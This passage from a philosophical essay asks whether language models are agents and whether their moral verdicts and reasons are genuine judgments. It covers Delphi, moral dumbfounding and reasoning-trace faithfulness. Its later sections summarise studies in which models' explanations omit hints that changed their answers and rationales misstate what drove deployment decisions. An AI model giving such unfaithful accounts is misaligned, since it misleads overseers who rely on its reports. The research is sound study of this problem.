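ChatGPT fails the individuality condition because people build and maintain it. It is also unclear what the individual would be, since it could be the text being processed, the fixed network or the hardware. ChatGPT fails the normativity condition because developers set its goals, and nothing is at stake for it if an answer is bad. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a model can often find its own errors when someone asks, but doesn't notice them otherwise. They acknowledge that this is less true of reasoning models, which now have some self-evaluation built in, but they would still say that the standard of correctness came from outside the model.

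ChatGPT partly meets the asymmetry condition. It writes only in response to a prompt, but each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, similarly treats a model as a dependent part of a collaborative agent, in which a person writes the prompts and corrects the results.

Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". Its training texts record the purposes of the people who wrote them, so its output has the structure of purposeful speech without a purpose of its own. In their terms it has derived intentionality, but at a further remove than a thermometer, because its meaning comes from writing, which itself derives from human thought. They think the conversation can still be a genuine experience for the person. When the man reads that he was overbearing, he may feel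 judged, but on this view the model has only combined what many people have written about such quarrels.

The weak point of this view is its demand for self-production. Barandiaran and Almendros don't require metabolism. They allow that a person's habits can form a self-sustaining network with its own norms, which is why someone can act as a philosopher and not just as an organism. They add that those who prefer to talk of representations could call this a self-sustaining network of beliefs. But then it isn't obvious why software couldn't do something similar, for example by keeping, revising and acting on a body of notes over several years. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves leave open the possibility of a genuinely digital form of agency.

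### A threshold that a machine could meet

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil looked for a threshold for agency that people and higher animals meet but that requires neither life nor consciousness. An agent's history, repertoire and environment all shape its actions, and its actions change them, for instance by adding a new skill to the repertoire. An agent must also develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. A capuchin monkey that learns from other monkeys to crack open food with a stone may then try the stone on everything it finds.

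Chatbots fall short because their developers prescribe what they learn and how. Without saved notes, every new conversation with the same chatbot also starts from the same point, so there is a type of system but no individual with a past. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil looked for what chatbots lack in two other systems. One was Smallville, whose characters they think might count as genuine agents within the simulation, although Park and colleagues compared them to animated Disney characters and didn't claim that they had agency. The other was Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues built around GPT-4. It could search the web, read technical documents, run code and operate laboratory equipment, and it carried out real chemical reactions from a short instruction.

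| System | History | Repertoire | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville character | Memories build up and shape later plans | Whatever the simulated town allows | Simulated |
| Coscientist | Starts afresh after each experiment | Four fixed tools | The web and a real laboratory |
| Proposed combination | Carries over from task to task | Can learn or write new tools | Real and changing |

*How two existing systems and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's proposal compare on the three factors.*

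They conclude that we should consider the combination a potential agent, and in 2024 they expected that someone might build one soon. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists many of the ingredients among the components that shape current products, including tools, external memory and closed-loop action, in which a system acts and then responds to the result. Whether a product meets the threshold depends mostly on whether it develops its own goals, and the test for that is vague. When Smallville characters accepted an invitation to the Valentine's party, their plans changed, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count this as forming new goals. But a shared calendar also adds a party when someone accepts an invitation. The difference must be that the characters accepted or declined based on their own histories, and a researcher could check this by changing a character's memories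 and seeing whether its answer changes.

### Simpler agents and longer tasks

Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, although he also presents it as a case against attributing agency. A cat can't repudiate a broken promise or answer for pushing a glass off a table, so it isn't an agent in the sense his first premise uses, but it is still an agent. His point about self-attributed action therefore doesn't apply to goal-directed agency. His point about intrinsic intentionality might apply, if having a goal requires states that mean something to the system. He denies that models have such states, though a cat presumably does.

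Some definitions of agency do not depend on this question. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it can proceed without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first approach fails. A system could score highly on all three without bearing any commitments, and regulators could have good reason to restrict it even if nobody could blame it.

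Memory and tools affect some of the arguments against models more than others. Suppose a laboratory leaves a system like Coscientist running for a week to improve the yield of a reaction. The system writes that the reaction will work at 80 degrees, runs it, reads a poor result from an instrument, notes that its estimate was too high and tries 70. Harnad's problem applies less clearly here, because "80 degrees" now connects to a heater as well as to other words. In an earlier paper, *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan argued that a bare model has no external reality to check its words against, and that a system would need to be more than a simple conversational agent to do so. The laboratory's system is more than that, because it runs reactions and reads the results.

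A connection to the world can't be enough for Keshet, since a thermometer has one too. But unlike a thermometer, which does nothing about a wrong reading, this system treats the poor result as showing that its earlier statement was wrong, and changes what it does. "Mistaken" describes the system at least as well as "malfunctioning". Its notes also let it identify the estimate as its own, if only in the sense that it corrects its later plans accordingly. Keshet would probably reply that this merely simulates ownership, because the system still works by producing tokens, but that reply depends on the argument from mechanism, which is the weakest part of his case.

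Barandiaran and Almendros have a better reason to resist attributing agency to the system. A week of unsupervised work makes it more clearly the source of what happens in the laboratory, so it comes closer to meeting the asymmetry condition. But the laboratory chose the goal and pays for the electricity, and nothing happens to the system if the yield stays low. They compare a model that relies on saved text to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to pursue his aims. He had aims of his own before he wrote anything down, and they think the model has none.

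## Are judgments alone enough?

The laboratory's system at least writes down why it lowers the temperature. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, gave moral verdicts without reasons. It responded to "helping a friend" with "it's good" and to "helping a friend spread fake news" with "it's bad". The public sent it more than four million queries, and researchers soon argued about whether a system like this judges anything.

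### How Delphi worked and where it failed

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built Delphi by taking a language model that could already answer common-sense questions and training it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million human judgments about everyday situations. On judgments from the same collection that it had not seen, Delphi's verdicts matched the human ones 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3.

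Four years later, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-3 reached 82.8% with examples in the prompt and GPT-4 reached 79.5% without any. Some of Delphi's lead probably came from having been trained on the same collection in the same format. The people who supplied the judgments were mostly educated white Americans, so a high score shows agreement with them rather than with people in general.

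Delphi's answers depended on more than single words. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

Delphi also made some odd mistakes. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as saying that it struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, it rated becoming a robot as bad but becoming a cyborg as acceptable. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that users easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it, and that the website added a disclaimer within days. In their journal article, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge its pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness.

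An example from Carnegie Council shows why a system's judgments are hard to interpret when it gives no reasons for them. Delphi rated it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. These verdicts don't contradict one another, but they put the limit absurdly high. A person who gave them could explain whether she was imagining a family of billionaires or had misread the amounts. Delphi gave no explanation, so its verdicts could reflect either of these, or no grasp of money at all.

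### Judging and predicting judgments

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that the whole approach is mistaken. They note that several of Delphi's source datasets draw heavily on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", and that the collection mixes moral judgments with other kinds. For example, Delphi output "it's bad" for drinking soy milk when one has a soy allergy, which is unwise rather than immoral.

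Talat and colleagues also object to treating the average moral opinion as the correct one. When many people guess the weight of an ox, the average guess can be close to the truth, because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. The average moral opinion can't be checked this way, and majorities in parts of Europe hold hostile views about Roma people. Societies revise their moral views through debate and dissent, as they did over slavery. Talat and colleagues argue that taking part in that debate requires agency, which Delphi lacks, yet its training method is based on the assumption that pairs of texts and judgments are enough.

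Talat and colleagues are right that matching current opinion isn't the same as contributing to a debate. An abolitionist in a slave-owning society had to reject the majority's view and say why. But they base their claim that Delphi lacks agency on earlier work, not on Delphi's lack of reasons. In that work, Bender and others argued that language models mimic without understanding and have no communicative intent, so the claim won't persuade anyone who rejects their argument. A hermit can also judge that lying is wrong without debating it with anyone, though she could presumably do so if a visitor disagreed.

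The later journal article gives a simpler reason to doubt that Delphi judges. Jiang and colleagues describe it there as a system for predicting the moral judgments of American participants. Someone who predicts that a jury will convict hasn't thereby judged the defendant guilty. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, make the same point about mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes numbers smaller, and would not be good at mathematics. Delphi's wording hides this difference because it output "it's wrong" rather than "most of these people would call it wrong".

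### A table of answers

A more general argument applies to any system that outputs only verdicts. A much smaller version of Block's lookup table, with one stored verdict for each question, could get full marks on any finite moral test without judging anything. So correct verdicts alone don't make a system a judge.

Delphi did more than look up answers in its training examples. Jiang and colleagues found that it reached 86.9% accuracy after training on 0.1% of them, or at most about 1,700 judgments. A lookup table of that size would have lacked an entry for almost every question in the test.

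The argument therefore leaves room for verdicts to be evidence, especially if the tester chooses new questions after the system is finished. Suppose a table covers 90% of the questions that a tester might ask, and the tester picks k of them at random. If the program never guesses, its chance of answering all of them is

0.9ᵏ

This is about 35% for ten questions and 0.5% for fifty. A long run of correct judgments on new questions is good evidence that something more general than a table produced them. But that something may only be knowledge of which phrases people tend to call wrong.

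### Three claims about a scarf

Davidson's holism suggests what the table lacks. He held that nobody can have a single belief on its own. In one of his examples, a dog barks up an oak tree, and we say it believes that the cat went up there. Davidson asked how the dog could have a belief about a tree without also believing, for example, that trees grow and that they burn. He didn't list which beliefs were required, but he thought that without many such beliefs, we would have no grounds for saying that the dog's belief was about a tree. He went on to deny that animals without language have beliefs, but someone can accept his holism without accepting this conclusion.

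Likewise, judging that lying is wrong requires some idea of what lying is and what follows from an act's being wrong. Consider three claims about a man who tells his aunt that he loves the ugly scarf she knitted him:

- **p:** What he told her was a lie.
- **If p then q:** If it was a lie, it was wrong.
- **Not q:** It wasn't wrong.

Each claim is plausible, but they can't all be true, because the first two imply that the man's remark was wrong. Someone who holds all three has to give one up. She might say that the remark wasn't a lie, because everyone understands such remarks as thanks, and keep a strict rule against lying. Or she might say that some lies are harmless, in which case she should be more lenient about other white lies too. Either way, she judges that the man's remark wasn't wrong, so we can't tell from that judgment alone which view she holds. We learn that from her other judgments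 and from what she says when someone points out the conflict.

A system that matches people's verdicts one at a time can accept all three claims, even if everyone it learns from is consistent. Suppose three crowdworkers answer as follows.

| | It was a lie | If a lie, then wrong | It wasn't wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tom | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ruth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

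*How three consistent people can produce an inconsistent majority.*

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar cite work by List and Philip Pettit to raise this problem for moral tests that treat a group's aggregated verdicts as the truth. A model could score perfectly on such a test by giving three answers that no sensible person would give together.

A table could in principle pass any fixed test of connected judgments if it included an answer for every sequence of questions. If a tester has N possible questions and asks k of them in a row, the table needs about Nᵏ entries for the last answer alone. That is manageable for three questions about the scarf, but 1,000 possible questions and ten turns would require 10³⁰ entries, far more than anyone could store. So a system that stays consistent through long, unplanned questioning is almost certainly doing something other than looking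 up answers. This makes connected judgments much better evidence than the same number of separate ones. Delphi handled each situation separately, so it never had to reconcile its verdicts.

### Tests that score reasoning

Newer models readily write justifications, but researchers have been slow to test those justifications. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, and three-quarters compared verdicts with a reference answer, such as crowdworkers' opinions. About half asked for justifications, and 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the justifications had grounded the verdicts.

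They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so researchers should stop looking for a single correct answer. A reasonable agent, on their view, reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. They also want the reasons to accurately explain the verdicts. They offer this as a standard for competence and explicitly make no claim about whether models can be blamed.

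In a more detailed test, Kilov and colleagues asked six models to read a moral scenario, identify the features that matter, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Members of the public did the same. Other people, 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second, then compared pairs of answers without rating the verdicts as right or wrong.

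The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research, and no model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks. The second used 12 new scenarios without the morally loaded language that signals what matters. Three of the models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered, and two of them also did worse at weighing it. None differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

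The results are estimates, β, of how well each model did compared with the human answers. They can be converted into the chance that a rater would prefer the model's answer:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
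| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

*Chance that a rater would prefer the model's identification of morally relevant features to the human one, calculated from Kilov and colleagues' estimates.*

These differences are modest, and the comparison favored the humans because Kilov and colleagues used each model's first answer but the best of several human answers to each scenario. They also acknowledge that raters may have responded to style. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, the experiment shows why conclusions alone are a poor summary of moral competence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached conclusions about as well as people did but was worse at picking out what mattered, and a test that scored only conclusions would have missed this.

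### People who cannot say why

A defender of Delphi can reply that people don't always have reasons either. In 2000, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy told participants about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said this was wrong. When they mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) reports that 20% approved at first and only 32% did by the end. Many of the rest kept their verdict while admitting they couldn't justify it. Haidt took this response, known as moral dumbfounding, as evidence that feelings and intuitions produce most moral judgments, and that people find reasons afterwards.

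Critics replied that these participants did have reasons. Jacobson suggested that the siblings were reckless, and that participants gave up arguing only because the interviewer was in charge. Royzman and colleagues (2015) asked participants whether they could believe that the affair would do no harm, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong in itself. They set aside anyone whose answers gave a reason to condemn the siblings. Of 53 participants, only four still seemed dumbfounded, and after a further interview only one did.

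*Reasons or Rationalisations* points out that people can agree with a reason that wasn't their motivating reason. The paper reports three online studies in which participants read the story and some counter-arguments, then had to say how anything could be wrong if nobody was harmed. They counted as dumbfounded if they chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason".

| Participants included | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
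|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Only those who endorsed neither principle (harm or norm) | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Also those who endorsed a principle without stating it themselves | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |

*Dumbfounded participants under Royzman and colleagues' rule (second row) and a revised rule (third row).*

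Royzman's rule clearly excludes too many people. In the largest study, it removed 66 of the 125 participants who said the siblings had done nothing wrong, on the ground that they had a reason to condemn the siblings. The online method also has a weakness, since participants may have chosen "I can't think of a reason" to avoid typing one. Even so, about one in six participants chose it, while far more said they had a reason.

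Another explanation, from Stanley and colleagues, is that people condemn the siblings for taking a risk. We blame a drunk driver even if he gets home safely, and Julie and Mark couldn't have known that their affair would turn out well. Participants who thought harm more likely also judged the behaviour more severely. In a further experiment, which replaced the siblings with first cousins, some participants read about three ways the affair could have gone badly, such as the contraception failing. They rated the behaviour's wrongness at 5.04 out of 7, compared with 4.57 among participants who read about irrelevant alternatives, such as a holiday in Switzerland.

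This shows that risk can affect the judgment, but the effect was small. The experiment also didn't check whether anyone was dumbfounded, so it can't show that dumbfounded people were silently relying on risk. Stanley and colleagues are more convincing when they say that someone who can't immediately state a reason may still have one.

### A reason each time, or the capacity to give one

Whichever side is right, a woman who insists that Julie and Mark did wrong but can't say why is still an agent and has still judged them. Agency therefore can't require a justification for every judgment. If her unsupported verdict counts as a judgment, it may seem unfair to dismiss Delphi's for lacking reasons.

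But she can explain many of her other verdicts. In this case, she also looked for reasons, offered some, and accepted that they didn't apply. A strong chess player may likewise be sure that a move is bad without being able to say why, and we take her seriously partly because she can explain so many other moves. Delphi had no comparable ability, since it output a short verdict in every case.

Great apes seem to be agents without being able to state reasons, and a person may not need to be able to state reasons to judge. A man who lost his speech to a stroke can't tell anyone why he is annoyed with a visitor who spilled his water. If his expression softens when he sees that she tripped over a cable, he is still responding to a reason. This suggests that his judgments need to depend on the relevant considerations, and that stating those considerations is one way to show that they do, usually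 the easiest.

Delphi showed a little of this dependence, since its verdicts on killing a bear changed with the purpose of the killing. A large enough set of verdicts on closely related cases can therefore be some evidence that a system responds to reasons, even without explanations. But the cases would need to show whether the system is responding to the reason or only to the wording. If a system approves of killing a bear to save a child, a tester could ask about killing one to save a child's balloon. If the system approved of that too, it would probably be responding to the phrase "save a child" rather than to the child's life.

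The same standard should apply to models that explain themselves. A model that sometimes fails to justify a verdict could still be an agent, since people fail too. When Bonnay and Enguehard gave GPT-4 some of Haidt's dumbfounding scenarios, it supplied reasons, but they had asked for them. A model that always produces another reason when a user rebuts the last one may give weaker evidence of weighing reasons than a person who admits she has run out.

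## Are reasons alone enough?

Delphi output verdicts without reasons, whereas newer models can write reasons for whichever verdict a user prefers. If asked to defend the man in the tea story, Claude can write that he was worried about his girlfriend's anxiety and only asked her a question. It can also argue, on request, that he was overbearing. This makes it doubtful that a model's reasons express any judgment. Even when no one tells a model which side to take, its reasons might fit its verdict well without having produced it.

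### Arguing for either side

How much an argument reveals about what someone thinks depends on whether she would have given it anyway. Let J be an argument against the man, and V the judgment that he was at fault. J is evidence of V to the extent that this ratio is above 1:

P(J | V) / P(J | not V)

If a user has told the model to argue against the man, it will write J whatever it would otherwise have concluded. The ratio is then about 1, and J is no evidence of the model's own judgment. If the user has only asked who was at fault, a model inclined to excuse the man would probably have written something else, so the ratio is higher. A jury can't learn what a barrister thinks of her client from her closing speech, but her husband might learn it from what she says that evening. Her skill at arguing both sides doesn't show that she has no opinions, and the same is true of a model.

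The objection is stronger if a neutral question also leads the model to argue for whichever side the wording favours. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found some evidence of this. When they retold a dilemma from a different point of view, the verdicts shifted systematically, although the conflict was the same. People's sympathies also depend on how a story is told, but such shifts still make one set of reasons weak evidence of a settled judgment.

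Some philosophers think that reasoning requires more than stating premises and a conclusion. Millière and Buckner discuss Paul Boghossian's "Taking Condition", which says that someone draws an inference only if she takes her premises to justify her conclusion. The barrister can set out her premises in court without taking them to justify her conclusion. Many philosophers reject the condition because it would exclude animals and most unconscious reasoning. But they still need a way to distinguish between a conclusion that someone reached from her premises and one that merely appears next to them.

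### Davidson's causal test

Davidson drew a distinction of this kind for actions in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". As Speaks (2004) sets out the argument in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, an agent's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. In Davidson's example, a man turns on a light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. He wanted to turn on the light but had no wish to alert anyone, so only turning on the light was intentional.

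An attitude and a belief can make an action reasonable without explaining it. Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, "yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". The woman who vacuums early out of spite is an example. Davidson concluded that the reason for which someone acts must cause the action, since he could find no other satisfactory account of the word "because". We can apply the same test to judgments by asking whether the considerations someone cites led her to her verdict.

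For an action to be intentional, the reasons for it must cause it in the right way. Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. One proposal is that a reason must keep guiding the action. A climber who let go on purpose would tighten his grip again if he saw rescuers arrive, but a climber whose nerves had failed might not be able to.

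A model's reasons could affect its verdict in a similarly defective way. Suppose the word "harmless" lowers the model's score for an act wherever it appears in the model's reasoning, even in the phrase "far from harmless". The reasoning would then cause the verdict, but the verdict would depend on the word rather than on the consideration it expresses.

### Two systems with the same correlation

Suppose two systems read the story about the man and the chicken. Both write "He showed no respect for himself or the animal" and score the act 95 for wrongness. In the first, a parallel system, the scenario S determines the reason J and the score V separately. In the second, a serial system, S determines J, and J determines V.

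Parallel: J = f(S), V = g(S)

Serial: J = f(S), V = h(J)

If h(f(S)) = g(S) for every scenario, the two systems always write the same things. In both, severe reasons accompany high scores, and a reader could work out the score from the reason equally well. In the parallel system, the reason and the score go together because they have a common cause, just as umbrellas and wet pavements appear together because rain causes both. No correlation between justifications and verdicts, including the high correlations that Bonnay and Enguehard reported for GPT-4, can therefore show which kind of system produced them.

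A researcher can test this by keeping the scenario the same and replacing the reason, for example with "He did it in private and harmed nobody", before the system computes the score.

| System | Score with its own reason | Score with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 95 | 95 |
| Serial | 95 | 40 |

*An imagined test of whether the verdict depends on the reason.*

Only the serial system's verdict depends on its reason. If the researcher deleted the parallel system's reason, the score would still be 95.

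Real models are harder to test because a consideration can influence a model's score even if the written reason describing it does not. The man's lack of respect, for example, may have influenced the score even if the model stated the score first. To test that, a researcher has to change the scenario or the model's internal representation of it. Bonnay and Enguehard's counter-arguments changed the prompt, so they could show at most that GPT-4's score responded to a consideration, not that the written justification produced the score.

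A score that stays at 95 is also ambiguous. The scenario may contain several reasons to condemn the act, so that when the researcher removes one, another is enough to keep the score at 95. If a woman misses a party because she is ill, illness is her reason even if she would otherwise have stayed home to revise. A system might also keep its score because the argument the researcher substituted is a bad one. A careful person would ignore a poor argument slipped into her notes, and we wouldn't conclude that her verdicts never depend on her reasons.

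### Hints that explanations leave out

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by adding an influence to the prompt that no good explanation would cite. Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often. Biases of this kind reduced accuracy by up to 36% across 13 kinds of task. The models' explanations supported the wrong answers and didn't mention the pattern.

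Both models are long out of date, but Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in models that write reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Averaged across hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rate was often lower for particular hints, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the result as less than 20%.

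These experiments show that the explanations were incomplete, but it is less clear that the stated reasons were false. Sandis gives the example of someone who smells bread, goes into the shop and buys a loaf. The smell moved him to go in, but it needn't be his reason for buying the loaf. Likewise, a hint might lead a model to look for considerations in favour of A, and those considerations might then produce the answer. A researcher could check this by rebutting the stated considerations while leaving the hint in place. If the model still answers A and finds new arguments for it, the stated considerations probably had little effect on its original answer.

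*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested the more recent models GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers edited factors in a case and compared the factors' effects on the models' decisions with what the models wrote in their rationales. Some factors changed the decisions substantially but didn't appear in the rationales, while the rationales emphasised others that had little influence. When the models were deciding whether to acquire evidence, 92% to 100% of rationales cited expected value, so the rationales couldn't explain why the models behaved differently.

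The later-stage rationales, about whether to halt a deployment, were more informative. For one type of rationale, targeted changes to the case made all four models halt the deployment every time, though the smallest group contained only 13 cases, so its true rate could be as low as 77%. The researchers also warn that a changed number is easier to name than a change spread through a paragraph, which may explain some omissions. Still, these rationales would partly inform and partly mislead a reader about what influenced the models' decisions.

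### Editing the reasoning

Other researchers keep the question fixed and change the reasoning trace. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or removed steps to test whether the model needed them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites this as part of the evidence that traces may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the trace and checks whether the rest of the trace follows them. These tests can give different results. An accountant who can add up a bill in her head doesn't need to write down the figures, but if she writes one down wrongly, her total may be wrong too.

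A changed answer doesn't prove that the model was following its reasons, because damaged text might confuse it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore uses changes that should lead to one particular new answer, and counts a success only if the model gives that answer. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) adds a control. The researchers change one intermediate value in a problem and use a separate program to calculate the new answer. They also make an edit that preserves the meaning and should leave the answer unchanged. In the chicken example, the serial system's score should fall from 95 to about 40, rather than just change, and stay there if the researcher rewrites "harmed nobody" as "nobody came to harm".

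Much of the text in a trace appears to make little difference to the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds a point in the reasoning after which the remaining steps have only a limited effect on the answer. Boppana and colleagues, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. This agrees with Cox and colleagues' finding that they could often predict the answer before the trace began. But a few steps can still matter. Other work described in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that a small set of sentences had an outsized influence.

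Task difficulty seems to explain some of the variation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that it influences how much the reasoning affects the answer, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies in which reasoning traces tended to be faithful when the model needed them to do well. Deciding who was at fault in a quarrel doesn't require a long calculation, so a model can answer immediately. This suggests that a model may often not need the reasoning it gives before a moral verdict.

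Even text that affects the answer may not do so through its meaning. Millière and Buckner report that the content of a trace can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is correct, and that some models performed better after training on nonsensical traces. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions a proposal that a trace is best seen as a stored state of the computation rather than a message to a reader. A knot in a handkerchief can remind its owner to buy milk, but nobody else could tell that from the knot. If traces are sometimes like this, removing one could change the verdict even though its sentences don't give the model's reasons.

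For moral decisions, the closest evidence comes from *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, which used 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which of two groups to save. In one condition the models reasoned before deciding, and in the other they decided and then gave reasons. Another model classified the reasons as consequentialist (concerned with outcomes) or deontological (concerned with duties and rules).

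| Measure | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons, from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist) | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Tendency to save the larger group, from 0 to 1 | 0.792 | 0.641 |

*Averages across all the models.*

When the models decided first, they saved the larger group less often but appealed more to outcomes. These results are compatible because the consequentialist reasons included things like a person's future contribution to society. Still, the same models presented a different moral outlook depending on whether they had to explain themselves before or after deciding.

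The models' reasons also predicted their choices better when the reasons came first. The researchers think this suggests that reasoning before a decision is more faithful than explaining it afterwards, but acknowledge that they can't establish causality. Their correlations compare models with one another, so a model's general outlook could be producing both its reasons and its choices, as in the parallel system. Putting the reasons first did change some decisions, which is better evidence that writing them matters. Editing individual reasons and seeing whether the car then saves different people would be an even better test.

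### How Claude adds two numbers

Researchers at Anthropic compared a model's explanation with its internal workings in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). They traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company has since replaced. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the total at around 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave 95.

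When a user asks Claude how it got 95, it replies that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method, which schools teach, correctly justifies the answer, but the network didn't use it. The model presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations and learned to add in some other way, so its sum and explanation are related in the same way as the parallel system's score and reason.

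The example concerns a procedure rather than a reason. A woman who catches a ball can't describe how her brain predicted its path, but nobody concludes that she didn't mean to catch it. Claude's mistake is more like her case than that of the manager who cites lateness to sack someone he dislikes. It is still a bad sign for moral explanations. A child who has just added two numbers in columns can report the steps because she went through them, but Claude reported steps it hadn't gone through and gave no sign that it was guessing.

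### Decision weights that models could report

Models can sometimes describe their own decisions correctly. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. An agent called Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats that differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers assigned each feature a random weight, wᵢ, between −100 and 100. The agent preferred the flat with the higher total, where xᵢ is how much of each feature the flat has:

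score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

The researchers showed the models 50 of each agent's choices but never the weights. They then used new choices to estimate the weights the models were using, and separately asked the models to state those weights. They also trained the models to report weights accurately for half of the agents and tested them on the other half.

| When the model reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
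|---|---|---|
| Before any training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

*Correlation between the weights that models reported and the weights that guided their choices.*

The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They couldn't have inferred them from their own answers either, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. The extra training also raised the correlation for preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

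A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained, so the reports were a rough guide at first. The experiment also measured whether models can report what drives their choices when asked. They could have this ability and still usually leave that information out, as Chen and colleagues found.

The main difficulty for Davidson's test is that training on the choices taught the models to weigh ceiling height in a certain way, but might separately have taught them to say that they weigh it that way. Training would then be a common cause of the weights and the reports. Plunkett and colleagues recognise this possibility and don't claim that the models were introspecting. To rule it out, a researcher would have to alter the weights inside the trained model and see whether its reports changed too.

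### Concepts that a researcher inserts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made changes of this kind to several Claude models. He counts a report as genuinely introspective only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes. The dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state from its earlier output doesn't qualify. The model must also register that it is in the state before it reports it. Lindsey says his experiments provide only indirect evidence that the models meet this last condition.

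He recorded the network's internal activity when it was about to discuss a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern for the concept. He then told the model that he might insert a thought, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best strength and location for the insertion, Claude Opus 4.1 detected it and named the concept about 20% of the time. It did so before the concept had appeared in its output. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never claimed to detect one.

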